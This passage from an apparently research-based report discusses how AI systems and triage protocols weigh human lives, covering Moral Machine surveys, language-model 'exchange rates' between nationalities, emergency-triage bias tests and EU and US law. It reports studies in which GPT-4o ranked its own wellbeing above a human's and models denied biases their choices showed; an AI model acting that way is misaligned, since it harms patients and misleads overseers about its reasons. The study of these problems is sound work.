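Some researchers have proposed that AI systems use the public's recorded preferences to make these decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18 million choices by 1.3 million Moral Machine users to model each person's preferences, so that a program could combine the models when a new dilemma arose. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also uses Moral Machine data, treating 137 countries as voters, each with weights taken from the data.

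The main objection is that a majority may be prejudiced. The Moral Machine did not ask about race, religion or disability. Bigman and Gray imagine a version that forces people to choose between Black and white pedestrians. The results might well show racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars, or that a manufacturer should build them.

Combining preferences can also leave a minority with less than its share of influence, even if nobody is prejudiced. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied the method of averaging everyone's weights. They treat each group's weights as an arrow, so that the angle *φ* between two arrows shows how much the groups disagree. At 90 degrees they disagree about half of all cases, and at 180 degrees about all of them. If the minority's share of the population is *α*, the average arrow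 lies at an angle *θ* from the majority's, where:

tan *θ* = *α* sin *φ* / (1 − *α* + *α* cos *φ*)

The minority gets its way in a fraction *θ*/*φ* of the disputed cases. For a minority of 20%, this is about 16% of disputes when the groups disagree about half of all cases, but only 6% when they disagree about five cases in six. If both groups misstate their preferences to gain an advantage, the majority wins every dispute whenever the outcome is stable.

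Preferences can be combined more fairly. A program could pick one person at random for each case and follow that person's weights, so the minority would decide 20% of disputes on average. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests voting rules meant to give minorities a proportional say over a series of decisions. But these methods don't answer the objection about prejudice. If a fifth of voters wanted cars to spare white pedestrians first, a proportional system would let them decide a fifth of the disputed crashes.

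Designers already choose which public preferences to follow. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes tests for driving software that use the Moral Machine to support saving more lives and putting people before pets. For age and sex, the tests instead follow ethical guidelines and require equal treatment.

### What a survey can settle

Surveys are good evidence of what people will accept, and so of which rules a government will have to explain. They can also help a government choose between rules that are all compatible with equal worth. For example, German and European law leave open whether a car should swerve away from five people towards one, and most people favour saving the larger group even when they can choose equal treatment instead. A legislature could reasonably consider this preference, along with the objections of people who usually travel alone.

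A patient's chance of survival has to be established from medical evidence, not surveys. Majority support also cannot make it fair to give a minority's lives less weight. Such a rule would harm people who did not vote for it, and most of the voters will never be in their position.

Age is an exception. Most young voters will grow old, so a public preference for saving the young has more authority than a preference for saving the rich or the able-bodied would. It would have even more authority if it came from a survey that included enough old people, had a neutrally worded option for equal treatment, and produced the same answers when repeated a month later.

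## Do language models value some lives more than others?

Developers train a language model on text and then adjust how it answers, so any preference it has between lives is usually a by-product of training. Researchers look for such preferences by having models choose between lives, much as researchers did with people in the Moral Machine experiment. They have found patterns in the choices of most models they tested, but the size of a preference depends heavily on how they ask the question.

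### An exchange rate for lives

The best-known attempt to answer this question is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers described two states of the world, A and B, and asked the model to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. They asked each question with the options in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever comes first. They counted a model that answered "A" both times as indifferent.

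They then gave every outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it, and chose the numbers that best fitted the answers. A model may answer the same question differently on different tries, so each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*². The chance that the model picks outcome *x* over outcome *y* is:

P = Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts 0 to 50%, 1 to about 84% and 2 to about 98%. If utilities fitted this way also predict answers not used in the fitting, the model's choices follow a consistent ranking. Across 23 models and 500 outcomes, larger models were more consistent. The largest preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes.

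To compare lives, the researchers used outcomes that combined a number with a group, such as lives in a particular country. For each group they fitted a curve:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *b* is the utility of one life, since ln 1 is 0, and *a* is how strongly the model's utility responds to the number of lives. Multiplying the number of lives by ten adds 2.3*a* to the utility, whether the number rises from 1 to 10 or from 100 to 1,000.

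An exchange rate is the number of lives of one group that a model's choices treat as equal to one life of another group. If both groups have the same *a*, setting their utilities equal gives:

exchange rate = exp((*b₁* − *b₂*) / *a*)

So if *b* is higher for the first group by 2.3*a*, one life in that group counts for ten in the other.

By this method, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. In a separate comparison measured in QALYs, it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny favouring any country when asked directly.

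Both a strong bias and a weak one can produce an exchange rate of ten to one. Suppose every outcome has a variance of 1. If *a* is 1, the gap between one Japanese and one American life is 2.3, and the model saves the Japanese person 95% of the time. If *a* is 0.2, the gap is only 0.46, and the model saves the Japanese person 63% of the time. The exchange rate is ten in both cases. The second model leans only slightly towards Japan, but it would also choose ten Americans over one American only 63% of the time, and such a weak response to numbers would also be alarming in a triage system.

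The rate can also change with the number of lives, which a single published rate does not show. If *a* is 1 for the first group and 1.25 for the second, and *b* is 2.3 higher for the first, then one life in the first group is worth 6.3 in the second. But a thousand lives in the first group are worth only about 1,600 in the second, or 1.6 each.

The models also could not answer that the lives were equal. This was the main objection to the Moral Machine, but it has less force here. A model that valued all lives equally and used nationality only to break ties would still save the larger group whenever the numbers differed. Its exchange rate would be close to one, so tie-breaking cannot explain a rate of ten to one. That rate could still be an artefact of making the model answer an odd question in one letter, without reasoning or the chance to refuse.

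### The same question inside a different task

Mazeika and colleagues had checked that the rankings held when the question was reworded, translated or preceded by irrelevant text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. They gave five models the same kind of choice as a bare question and as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The models could reason for a few hundred words before choosing. The 50 outcomes included preventing a death in each of seven world regions, along with sums of money, rescued animals and changes to the AI itself.

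The broad ranking hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between any two. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio ranged from 1.69 for a small Llama model to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the group.

The 2.47 figure covers every kind of outcome, including money and animals. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates differently, by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, which can give extreme results when the second utility is close to zero. When they priced lives in money, the rate varied by a factor of about 1.9.

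If a ten-to-one exchange rate between two nationalities varied 2.47-fold around its middle value, it would range from about 6.4 to 15.7. The ten would not be a fixed property of the model, but the model would favour the same nationality in every setting. A rate of 1.5 would range from about 0.95 to 2.4, so the model would favour one group in some tasks and the other in others. The finding therefore weakens the evidence for small exchange rates more than for large ones.

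Claude Sonnet 4.6's priorities sometimes shifted strangely between settings. When it was writing a school essay, for six of the seven regions it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings. Yet its ranking of the regions' lives against each other barely changed. Only the Reddit post produced more unusual rankings than the bare question, so the bare question wasn't a neutral baseline.

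### Does a preferred outcome change what a model does?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the forced choices on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.6 Plus. These models also ranked lives by nationality and religion. A fitted ranking correctly predicted 93% of the choices about nationality that the researchers had set aside, and 99% of those about religion. These results show that newer models still favour some groups, but not whether any of them would trade ten lives for one. A model that always preferred 100 lives in one country to 101 in another would be perfectly predictable even though it was almost impartial.

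The researchers then tested whether the models would do better work for an outcome they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, incident reports or translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome, such as saving a number of people of a particular nationality. For one entry, the prize came from the top third of the model's ranking, and for the other, from the bottom third. Other models, which couldn't see the prize, judged which of the two entries was better.

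The entry written for the preferred prize won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The method could detect differences in quality, because entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time. Models also wrote worse when the prize was plainly harmful, so they could respond to what a prize would pay for, but their own rankings made no measurable difference.

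This is good evidence against the idea that the models covertly act to save the groups they favour. It matters less for hospitals, because a doctor who asks which of two patients to treat first is asking the model to choose, as the original test did. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did match their donation advice and the requests they refused. Mazeika and colleagues had also found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions.

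### Two kidney studies that seem to disagree

Dickerson and colleagues gave nine models the kidney allocation questions that earlier researchers had put to people. When two patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as people did. But the models' answers were far more uniform: 0.2% to 6.2% went against the majority, compared with about 17% of people's answers.

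When the younger patient drank more, two DeepSeek models always chose that patient, however much they drank. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' ages. In another set of questions, the models gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours that patient could work afterwards, and less to how long each patient had waited.

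The models also rarely flipped a coin when given the option. Replacing the coin flip with answers such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, to give a kidney to one of two patients or let the choice be made randomly. Patient A had no harmful habit. Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs, but had since stopped. In the original study with people, 68% chose Patient A, 3% chose Patient B and the rest chose the random option. The models chose the random option in 83% of their answers.

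In a related set of cases, the models and people gave almost the same average ratings for patients' responsibility for their own behaviour, 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But the models rated it much less fair than people did to let a patient's habit decide who got the kidney.

| | Dickerson and colleagues | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the patients differ | Age, drinking, dependants and other features | One past habit |
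| Prognosis | Not equalised | The same for both |
| Models | Nine, from 2024 and 2025 | 12, mostly from 2026 |
| Usual answer | The younger patient or lighter drinker | Decide randomly |

The wording of the third option explains little of the difference. Hosseini and colleagues tried several versions on five of their models, which chose the option 79% of the time when it said "decide randomly", 78% for "leave it to chance", 74% for "flip a coin" and still 59% for "decline to choose".

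The surrounding questions had a larger effect. In the main experiment, each model worked through many cases in one conversation and answered questions about blame and fairness along the way. With each question in a fresh conversation, the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%, which is still far above the rate in the first study.

The two studies' results may also differ because they tested different models. Only Llama 3.3 appears in both, and newer models may leave such choices to chance more often. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped a coin more often than any other model in the first study, though less often than people did. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose randomly in almost every kidney case.

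The most plausible explanation is that the cases differed. In the second study, a doctor said that Patient B was unlikely to relapse and would live as long as Patient A, so the habit could count only as a reason for blame. In the first study, heavy drinking could also be evidence that a transplant would do less good, and a patient's age could affect how many years the kidney would add. The models may use a habit to predict how much a patient would benefit, but not to punish the patient.

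Hosseini and colleagues' cases about hip replacements give this explanation some support. Smoking doesn't cause the hip disease in these cases, but it makes infection after surgery more likely. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the non-smoker in 85% of them, whereas it chose randomly in every kidney and lung cancer case. But most models didn't change in this way, and the average difference between the kinds of case could be due to chance. A better test would give the same current models the first study's pairs twice, once unchanged and once with the added statement that both patients have the same prognosis.

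Averages across models can also mislead a hospital, which would probably use only one model. Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to the patient without the habit almost every time and never chose randomly. GPT-5.4 mini chose the patient with the habit in about a fifth of its answers. A single person who decided this way would affect a few patients, while a widely used model would apply the same policy wherever it was used.

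### Changing one word in an emergency record

Kidney questions describe patients in a line or two, whereas *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) used 120 real emergency cases. The researchers ran swap tests in which they copied each record, changing only the patient's race, and asked five families of open models to rate how urgently the patient needed care on a five-level scale. The table shows the results of 1,440 comparisons per model.

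| Model | Urgency changed | More urgent for the Black version | More urgent for the white version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |

Some of these changes are probably noise, because the models' settings allowed their answers to vary from run to run. If noise changes answers equally often in both directions, the smaller number in each row is a rough estimate of its size. For Qwen3, subtracting 25 from 80 leaves 55 changes, or 3.8% of the comparisons. The same calculation gives 2.6% for Phi-4 and 7.0% for Mistral. Averaged over all cases, the gap was less than a tenth of a level.

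The models' bias is the opposite of the one in SOFA, which gives Black patients lower priority for a ventilator than it should. Nobody chose the models' bias, and it moves some patients down an emergency queue by moving others up, though someone might welcome it as compensation for poorer care elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also found that the models were about equally accurate for both versions, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

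Five copies of a model then discussed each case and agreed on an answer, as in some proposed medical systems. The gap still favoured the Black version in all 20 combinations of five models and four ways of organising the discussion. Removing every mention of race just before the final decision changed the gap by at most about 0.02 of a level. By then the earlier answers about urgency and tests had become proxies for race. Asking each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

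Removing race from the record before the models read it reduced their accuracy only slightly. A swap test would then find no gap, because the two versions would be identical. But other details in a real record could still indicate the patient's race, so removing the label may not necessarily remove the bias.

### Frequent visitors and psychiatric patients

Labels other than race may do more harm. In *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, the journalist Darlene Alexander (2026) describes a study by Philip Jarrett and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. The researchers used real records from two American hospitals to pair patients who looked equally ill on arrival. In each pair, only one patient later got worse. When given neutral summaries, the models identified that patient more often than chance.

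The researchers then added one detail to the summary of the patient who would get worse. Describing her as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the model's choice away from her in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising phrases turned the choice away from her more often than neutral phrases for the same fact, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

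A hospital could defend taking frequent visits into account if they predicted that a patient was less ill, but a difference that depended only on how the same visits were described would be hard to defend. Jarrett and colleagues also knew which patient had got worse, so they could tell a harmful change from a merely different answer, which most swap tests can't do.

Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shifts. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues. If mentioning a Black patient's race leads a model to treat her as more urgent, and she is the one who later gets worse, the mention improves the model's choice. A test that measures only harm to that patient would not flag this as a problem.

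The effect of a label also varies between models. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports that one small model changed its triage level in 26% of cases when the record mentioned active or past substance use, usually to a less urgent level. Another model changed its level in 8% of cases, mostly to a more urgent one. But the first model also changed its answer in 13% of cases when the record said the patient did not use such substances. Its answers were evidently sensitive to almost any added detail, so a swap test needs to include neutral details for comparison.

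### Can a model explain its choice?

Asking a model for its reasons is a poor substitute for a swap test. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues collected 1,983 written explanations from cases where changing the race had changed the final decision, and none of them mentioned race.

Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, found the same problem with gender. In their cases, two people proposed different solutions to a conflict at work, in a family, in education or in public life. Swapping their genders changed about 8% of the decisions made by seven models, and most of these changes favoured whichever solution the woman proposed. When asked whether gender had influenced them, the models often answered that it had not, even when the swap had changed their decision.

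These results also call for some caution about the second kidney study, in which Hosseini and colleagues read the reasoning of models that held a patient responsible but still chose randomly. In 97% of those cases, the model acknowledged the patient's responsibility and then appealed to fairness. This doesn't show that the argument caused the choice. The better evidence is that the models still mostly chose randomly when the researchers changed the wording, the habit and the disease.

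### Larger models on the Moral Machine

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 model configurations. For each one, Takemoto measured how strongly nine features affected its choices, including age, sex, social status and the number of people. The distance *D* between these nine effects and people's own fell as the model's size *S* increased:

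*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large was about 21% closer to people's choices. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained about half of the variation between models in how close they came. Extended reasoning also brought models closer, especially small ones.

Takemoto describes a smaller distance as better alignment with human preferences, but these are the preferences people showed when they had to choose, and they include sparing the young, women and people of high status. A model that copied them perfectly would break the German ban on weighting by personal characteristics. If a model ignored age but matched people on everything else, its distance from them would be about 0.49, because visitors spared the young 49 percentage points more often than the old.

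Bigman and Gray found that most people want cars to treat everyone equally when given that option. So a larger model may better reproduce people's forced choices without being closer to what they want from a car. Repeating the experiment with an option for equal treatment would show whether larger models also match people's answers more closely when that option is available.

### What developers tell their models

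OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, say that a model acting as a decision-maker should apply the same reasoning to different groups of people. The model should not discriminate or show a preference on grounds such as age, disability, race, gender or national origin, unless the law requires it. Relevant facts may still justify different answers.

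A model that traded ten American lives for one Japanese life in a real decision would clearly break this rule. It is less clear whether choosing the younger of two kidney patients would break it. Favouring youth for its own sake would, but if the model chose the younger patient because it expected the kidney to help her for longer, her age is arguably a relevant fact. Like the wording of other bans, the rule doesn't specify whether years of life may count. It also doesn't list drinking or smoking, so it protects drinkers and smokers less than most models in Hosseini and colleagues' study did.

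Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It lists fairness, justice and equality among many values that Claude should weigh against one another, but doesn't rank them. It also says that businesses using Claude may not direct it to discriminate illegally against the people it is serving. In a hospital, however, the person using Claude is probably a doctor. The patients competing for a ventilator may never speak to it, so they would have to rely on the general commitment to fairness and on the law.

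The constitution also recommends the golden rule and the veil of ignorance as aids to moral reasoning. These don't settle the dispute over QALYs, because Singer and his co-authors used the veil of ignorance to defend QALYs.

Mazeika and colleagues propose changing a model's preferences directly instead of relying on written rules. They simulated a citizens' assembly with profiles based on American census data and trained a model to make the choices the assembly preferred. This reduced the model's political bias, including on questions outside its training. If the method were applied to choices between lives, the result would depend on which answers the assembly could give, as in any survey. If the assembly had to choose between an American and a Japanese life and couldn't call them equal, the model would learn from the same kind of forced choice that produced the exchange rate.

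## How could a rule against weighting lives be written and checked?

The German and European bans on weighting lives leave unclear how a car's software may still use someone's age, and it is equally unclear how hospitals may use disability. A legislator could be more exact by choosing one of four kinds of rule. An input ban keeps named characteristics out of the formula. A value-weight ban lets the formula use them to predict short-term survival, but not to count one survivor for more than another. An equal-results rule requires similar outcomes for different groups, and a lottery rule gives a chance to everyone who can benefit.

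### Two hundred patients, 100 ventilators

Suppose 200 patients will die without ventilation and the hospital has 100 ventilators. With treatment, half of the patients would have an 80% chance of survival and the other half 40%. Ten patients in the 80% group and 30 in the 40% group are disabled.

| Rule | Survivors | Disabled patients treated | Disabled survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-weight ban: rank by chance of survival | 80 | 10 of 40 (25%) | 8 |
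| Input ban, if the score misses a real risk | 71 | 31 of 40 (77%) | 15 |
| Input ban, if the score mistakes disability for acute illness | 76 | 4 of 40 (9%) | 2 |
| Equal treatment rates for disabled and other patients | 76 | 20 of 40 (50%) | 12 |
| Lottery weighted by chance of survival | 67 | 17 of 40 (42%) | 9 |
| Equal lottery | 60 | 20 of 40 (50%) | 10 |

The value-weight ban is easiest to state as a formula. Let *pᵢ* be patient *i*'s chance of surviving with a ventilator, and *wᵢ* how much that survival counts. The hospital treats the 100 patients with the highest values of:

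*wᵢ* × *pᵢ*

The ban sets every patient's weight, *w*, at 1 and lets age or disability affect only *p*, the estimated chance of survival. Germany's section 5c worked this way if it let doctors use age as evidence of that chance. The rule saves the most people and counts everyone's survival equally. But 25% of disabled patients get a ventilator, compared with 56% of the others, and nobody in the half of patients less likely to survive gets one.

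An input ban gives the same result if blood tests and other measurements already reveal everyone's true chances. But if only a diagnosis of muscle disease would reveal the poorer chances of the 30 disabled patients in the weaker half, a score that can't use the diagnosis puts their chances at 80%. Then 130 patients look equally strong and draw lots. About 71 people survive, and disabled patients do better than under any other rule in the table. If the score instead counts a stable disability as acute illness, as SOFA can, the ten disabled patients in the stronger half look as weak as those in the weaker half. The hospital treats the remaining 90 strong patients first and draws lots among the other 110 for the last ten ventilators, so only 9% of disabled patients get one. An input ban is simple to enforce, but the legislator can't tell from its wording whether it will help or harm disabled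 patients.

A rule requiring equal results must specify which results should be equal. If disabled and other patients must get treatment at the same rate, the hospital gives 20 ventilators to disabled patients and 80 to the others, starting with the strongest in each group. This saves four fewer people than ranking everybody together, but it saves more people than either lottery, including more disabled people. If the two groups must instead survive at the same rate, about 73 people live.

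Under equal treatment rates, ten non-disabled patients, each with an 80% chance of survival, go without ventilators that are given to disabled patients with a 40% chance. The hospital is acting as if *w* were 2 for disabled patients, so the rule requires the kind of weighting that the other bans forbid. A supporter can answer that disabled people would otherwise suffer most of the harm from the shortage, but can't also claim that every survivor counts the same.

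A reserve is a milder version because it sets aside only part of the supply. *Do Black and Indigenous Communities Receive their Fair Share of Vaccines* (2020) simulated reserving 20% or 40% of vaccine doses for people in deprived areas. With only 20 million doses available, neither reserve changed the allocation, so the size of a reserve is a poor guide to its effect.

An equal lottery uses forecasts only to decide who can benefit, so a biased forecast can do little harm. It also gives everyone in the weaker half a 50% chance of treatment. But it saves 20 fewer people than ranking does. Two more disabled patients survive and 22 fewer of the others do, so it is an inefficient way to help disabled people as a group. A better argument for it is that each person gets an equal chance. The weighted lottery gives each patient a chance in proportion to *p*, or 67% for the stronger half and 33% for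 the weaker. It saves about a third of the 20 lives lost by not ranking, but makes the hospital rely on its forecasts again.

### What simulations found

In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) simulated a ventilator shortage using the records of 3,707 admissions in which patients received a ventilator at hospitals around Rochester, New York, in 2020 and 2021. They assumed that there was one ventilator for every two patients and that anyone without one would die. The table shows how many more people survived under each rule than under a lottery, per 1,000 patients in each column's group.

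| Rule | All patients | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29.1 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado: SOFA, other illnesses and age | 26.3 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| Exact SOFA score | 16.6 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York: three SOFA bands | 13.1 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Maryland: SOFA bands and severe illness | 8.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

Ranking by SOFA saved about 17 more people per 1,000 than a lottery, compared with 100 more per 1,000 (20 among 200 patients) in the invented example. One reason the gain from SOFA was smaller is that it didn't separate these patients well. Scores were 7 or lower in 86% of admissions, and New York's rule put all of those patients in its top band and drew lots among them, so the rule was close to a lottery.

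The method also made ranking look less useful. The researchers paired patients at random and gave the ventilator to the higher-ranked patient in each pair, so they sometimes had to choose between two strong patients or two weak ones. In the 200-patient example, this method would save 70 people, compared with 80 if everyone were ranked at once. A hospital whose patients arrive over several days can't rank them all at once either, so the number of extra deaths under a lottery probably lies somewhere between the two results. That number also depends on how severe the shortage is. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, even the best rule saved only about five more people per 1,000 than a lottery.

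These results count against banning age as an input. Ranking by age alone saved 12 more people per 1,000 than ranking by SOFA, because 93% of patients under 25 survived and only about half of those over 85 did. It also saved the most life-years, so the hospital wouldn't have had to choose between saving more lives and saving more life-years. But ranking by age alone would put a 30-year-old with almost no chance of survival ahead of a 50-year-old with a good chance. A value-weight ban would allow a model that combined age with organ function, which should predict survival better than either alone.

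The Black and Hispanic patients were younger on average than the white patients, so the youngest-first rule favoured them. New York's rule gave all three groups nearly equal treatment rates. Herington and colleagues warn that choosing New York's rule for its equality would be "levelling down", making groups more equal mainly by leaving some worse off. Compared with the youngest-first rule, it would save 9 more white patients per 1,000, but 86 fewer Black patients and 133 fewer Hispanic patients. White patients gain, so this isn't pure levelling down. Still, a regulator who looked only at equality between groups would miss how many people in each group had died.

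The study covered one hospital system, gave no results for disabled patients and didn't include moving ventilators from one patient to another. Its white patients had slightly higher SOFA scores than its Black patients, but Miller and colleagues found that SOFA put Black patients at a disadvantage across its range. Because results can differ this much, a regulator would need to repeat the check locally instead of certifying a protocol once for the whole country.

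Telling hospitals to use short-term survival isn't enough either. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two guidelines to the same past intensive care patients. One put 4.3% of admissions in the lowest priority group and the other put 8.9%, and the patients in those two groups were substantially different.

Software might find better compromises than these protocols. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Health Care Resources* (2023) trained a program by trial and error to allocate ventilators, with fairness between groups as one of its goals. The paper measured evenness by dividing the lowest group's treatment rate by the highest group's. With ventilators for about half of the demand, the program's allocation was roughly as even as a lottery's and more even than ranking by SOFA or treating the youngest first.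 In the 200-patient example, ranking by survival scores 25/56, or 0.44, on this measure. The equal lottery and the equal-treatment rule both score 1, although one saves 16 more people than the other, so the measure is useful only alongside a count of survivors.

### Four ways to check a system

The obvious check, a swap test, suits an input ban but can wrongly pass or fail a system under a value-weight ban. SOFA would pass despite its errors about disability, while MELD 3.0 would fail because of a sex term that makes its predictions more accurate. A better version would state each patient's chance of survival and hold it fixed while swapping the characteristic. If two patients both have a 60% chance and the system's choice still depends on which of them is disabled, disability is affecting *w* as well as *p*. This works for a language model, whose weights nobody can read, but the inspector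 still has to check separately that the system's own estimates of *p* are right.

Inspectors would need to check calibration, meaning whether forecasts match actual survival rates, in each group, and it can be hard to find enough patients. Suppose a score gives people with a certain disability a 60% chance of survival when the true figure is 70%. An inspector would need the records of about 180 such patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the error, and for a rare condition that could mean combining data from many hospitals. The check also fails when hospitals use the score to ration treatment. If a hospital refuses someone a ventilator because of a low forecast and she dies, her death seems to confirm the forecast. Inspectors therefore need records from times when everyone got treatment, and those patients may differ from the ones in a pandemic.

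One possible repair is to compare each patient's score with their own earlier score. According to *Simulating crisis triage*, most protocols use only the SOFA score from the day of triage, but some also use an earlier score to see whether the patient is improving. A stable disability adds the same points to both scores, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

An inspector can also read the objective function, the formula for what a system is designed to maximise. This is the most direct way to find a multiplier for youth, a quality weight or a count of life-years, but it won't show that a proxy has distorted the survival estimates. It is also less informative when a neural network has learned how to pursue the objective, because the network may use a strategy that nobody expected. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021)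 instead develops triage rules simple enough for people to read, and compares them in simulations with New York's guidelines and with first come, first served.

A check should also cover small technical choices. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* and the Rochester study both counted missing SOFA measurements as normal, which is common practice. If nobody has tested a patient's blood, she may therefore appear healthier than she is and move up the list.

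Logs and appeals can catch errors in individual cases. A useful log records the data the system had, the score, the ranking, and any staff decision to depart from the ranking, with the reason. Inspectors could then see, for example, whether doctors overruled the ranking more often when it favoured disabled patients. But the log leaves out people whom a nursing home never sent to hospital. An appeal has to be very fast to help someone who needs a ventilator within the hour, and a family can't contest a score without knowing what went into it.

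### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has no explicit rule against weighting lives, but it classes emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. The law permits high-risk systems, but developers must examine their data for biases, build in automatic logs and enable people to oversee the system. The Act doesn't specify whether a triage system may count life-years.

These duties have not started yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for triage systems that the Act itself lists as high-risk, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are medical devices, a year later.

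Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the earlier deadline applies, for example, to a system that prioritises emergency department patients without making any clinical assessment. A program that predicts survival from organ function probably does make a clinical assessment, so it may well count as a medical device and have until August 2028 to comply.

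If a hospital's system is in use before the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old triage program indefinitely, provided nobody substantially redesigned it. The Act may not cover fixed points tables at all, because it applies to software that infers how to produce its results, not to simple rules that people have written out in full. A computer that only adds up SOFA points would probably fall outside it.

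One part of the amendment is already useful. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin and health, which makes it hard to check calibration by group. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict safeguards and when no other data would do. The amendment extends this permission to hospitals and others that use the systems, though it doesn't oblige them to run the check.

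### Section 1557 in the United States

American discrimination law covers paper protocols as well as software. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. In 2024 HHS applied it to "patient care decision support tools", and Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* notes that these include tools that aren't automated. The rule arose partly from disputes over pandemic triage. According to the National Law Review, HHS's civil rights office decided to regulate such tools after learning of possible bias in states' crisis standards of care.

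Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. One flaw in this duty is that a race-blind score such as SOFA may not count as measuring race, so a hospital might never have to examine it, although the general ban on discrimination still applies.

Enforcement has weakened since then. When the deadline arrived in 2025, HHS was reorganising and had removed several online compliance guides, according to the American College of Radiology. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The provision on decision support tools remains in force and isn't among the cancelled provisions listed in a Federal Register notice (2026).

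A change that HHS announced in July 2026 may matter more. HHS will no longer hold organisations liable under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act for policies that affect racial groups unequally without intent to discriminate. It will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intent. LeadingAge (2026), an association of providers of services for older people, reports that the change took effect immediately, without public consultation.

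Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital could now argue that an accidental racial error in a triage score breaks neither law. The courts may disagree. The change doesn't remove HHS's rules on disability discrimination under Section 504. So if SOFA unintentionally ranks a disabled patient and a Black patient too low, the disabled patient probably has the stronger complaint.

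### Must a person make the final choice?

Many people would also require that a person make the decision, with software only advising. A doctor can notice facts that the system doesn't have, such as that the woman with the low coma score has never spoken. Patients and families also need someone who can explain the decision and answer for it. The AI Act requires human oversight in addition to the other duties it imposes. The European Commission says that a developer can't take a triage system out of the high-risk class just by requiring a person to be involved.

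Experiments suggest that people often fail to correct a system's mistakes. In a study published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a standard AI model raised this by about 3 percentage points, but advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. One of the biases was to diagnose pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model relied on hardly helped the clinicians notice the bias.

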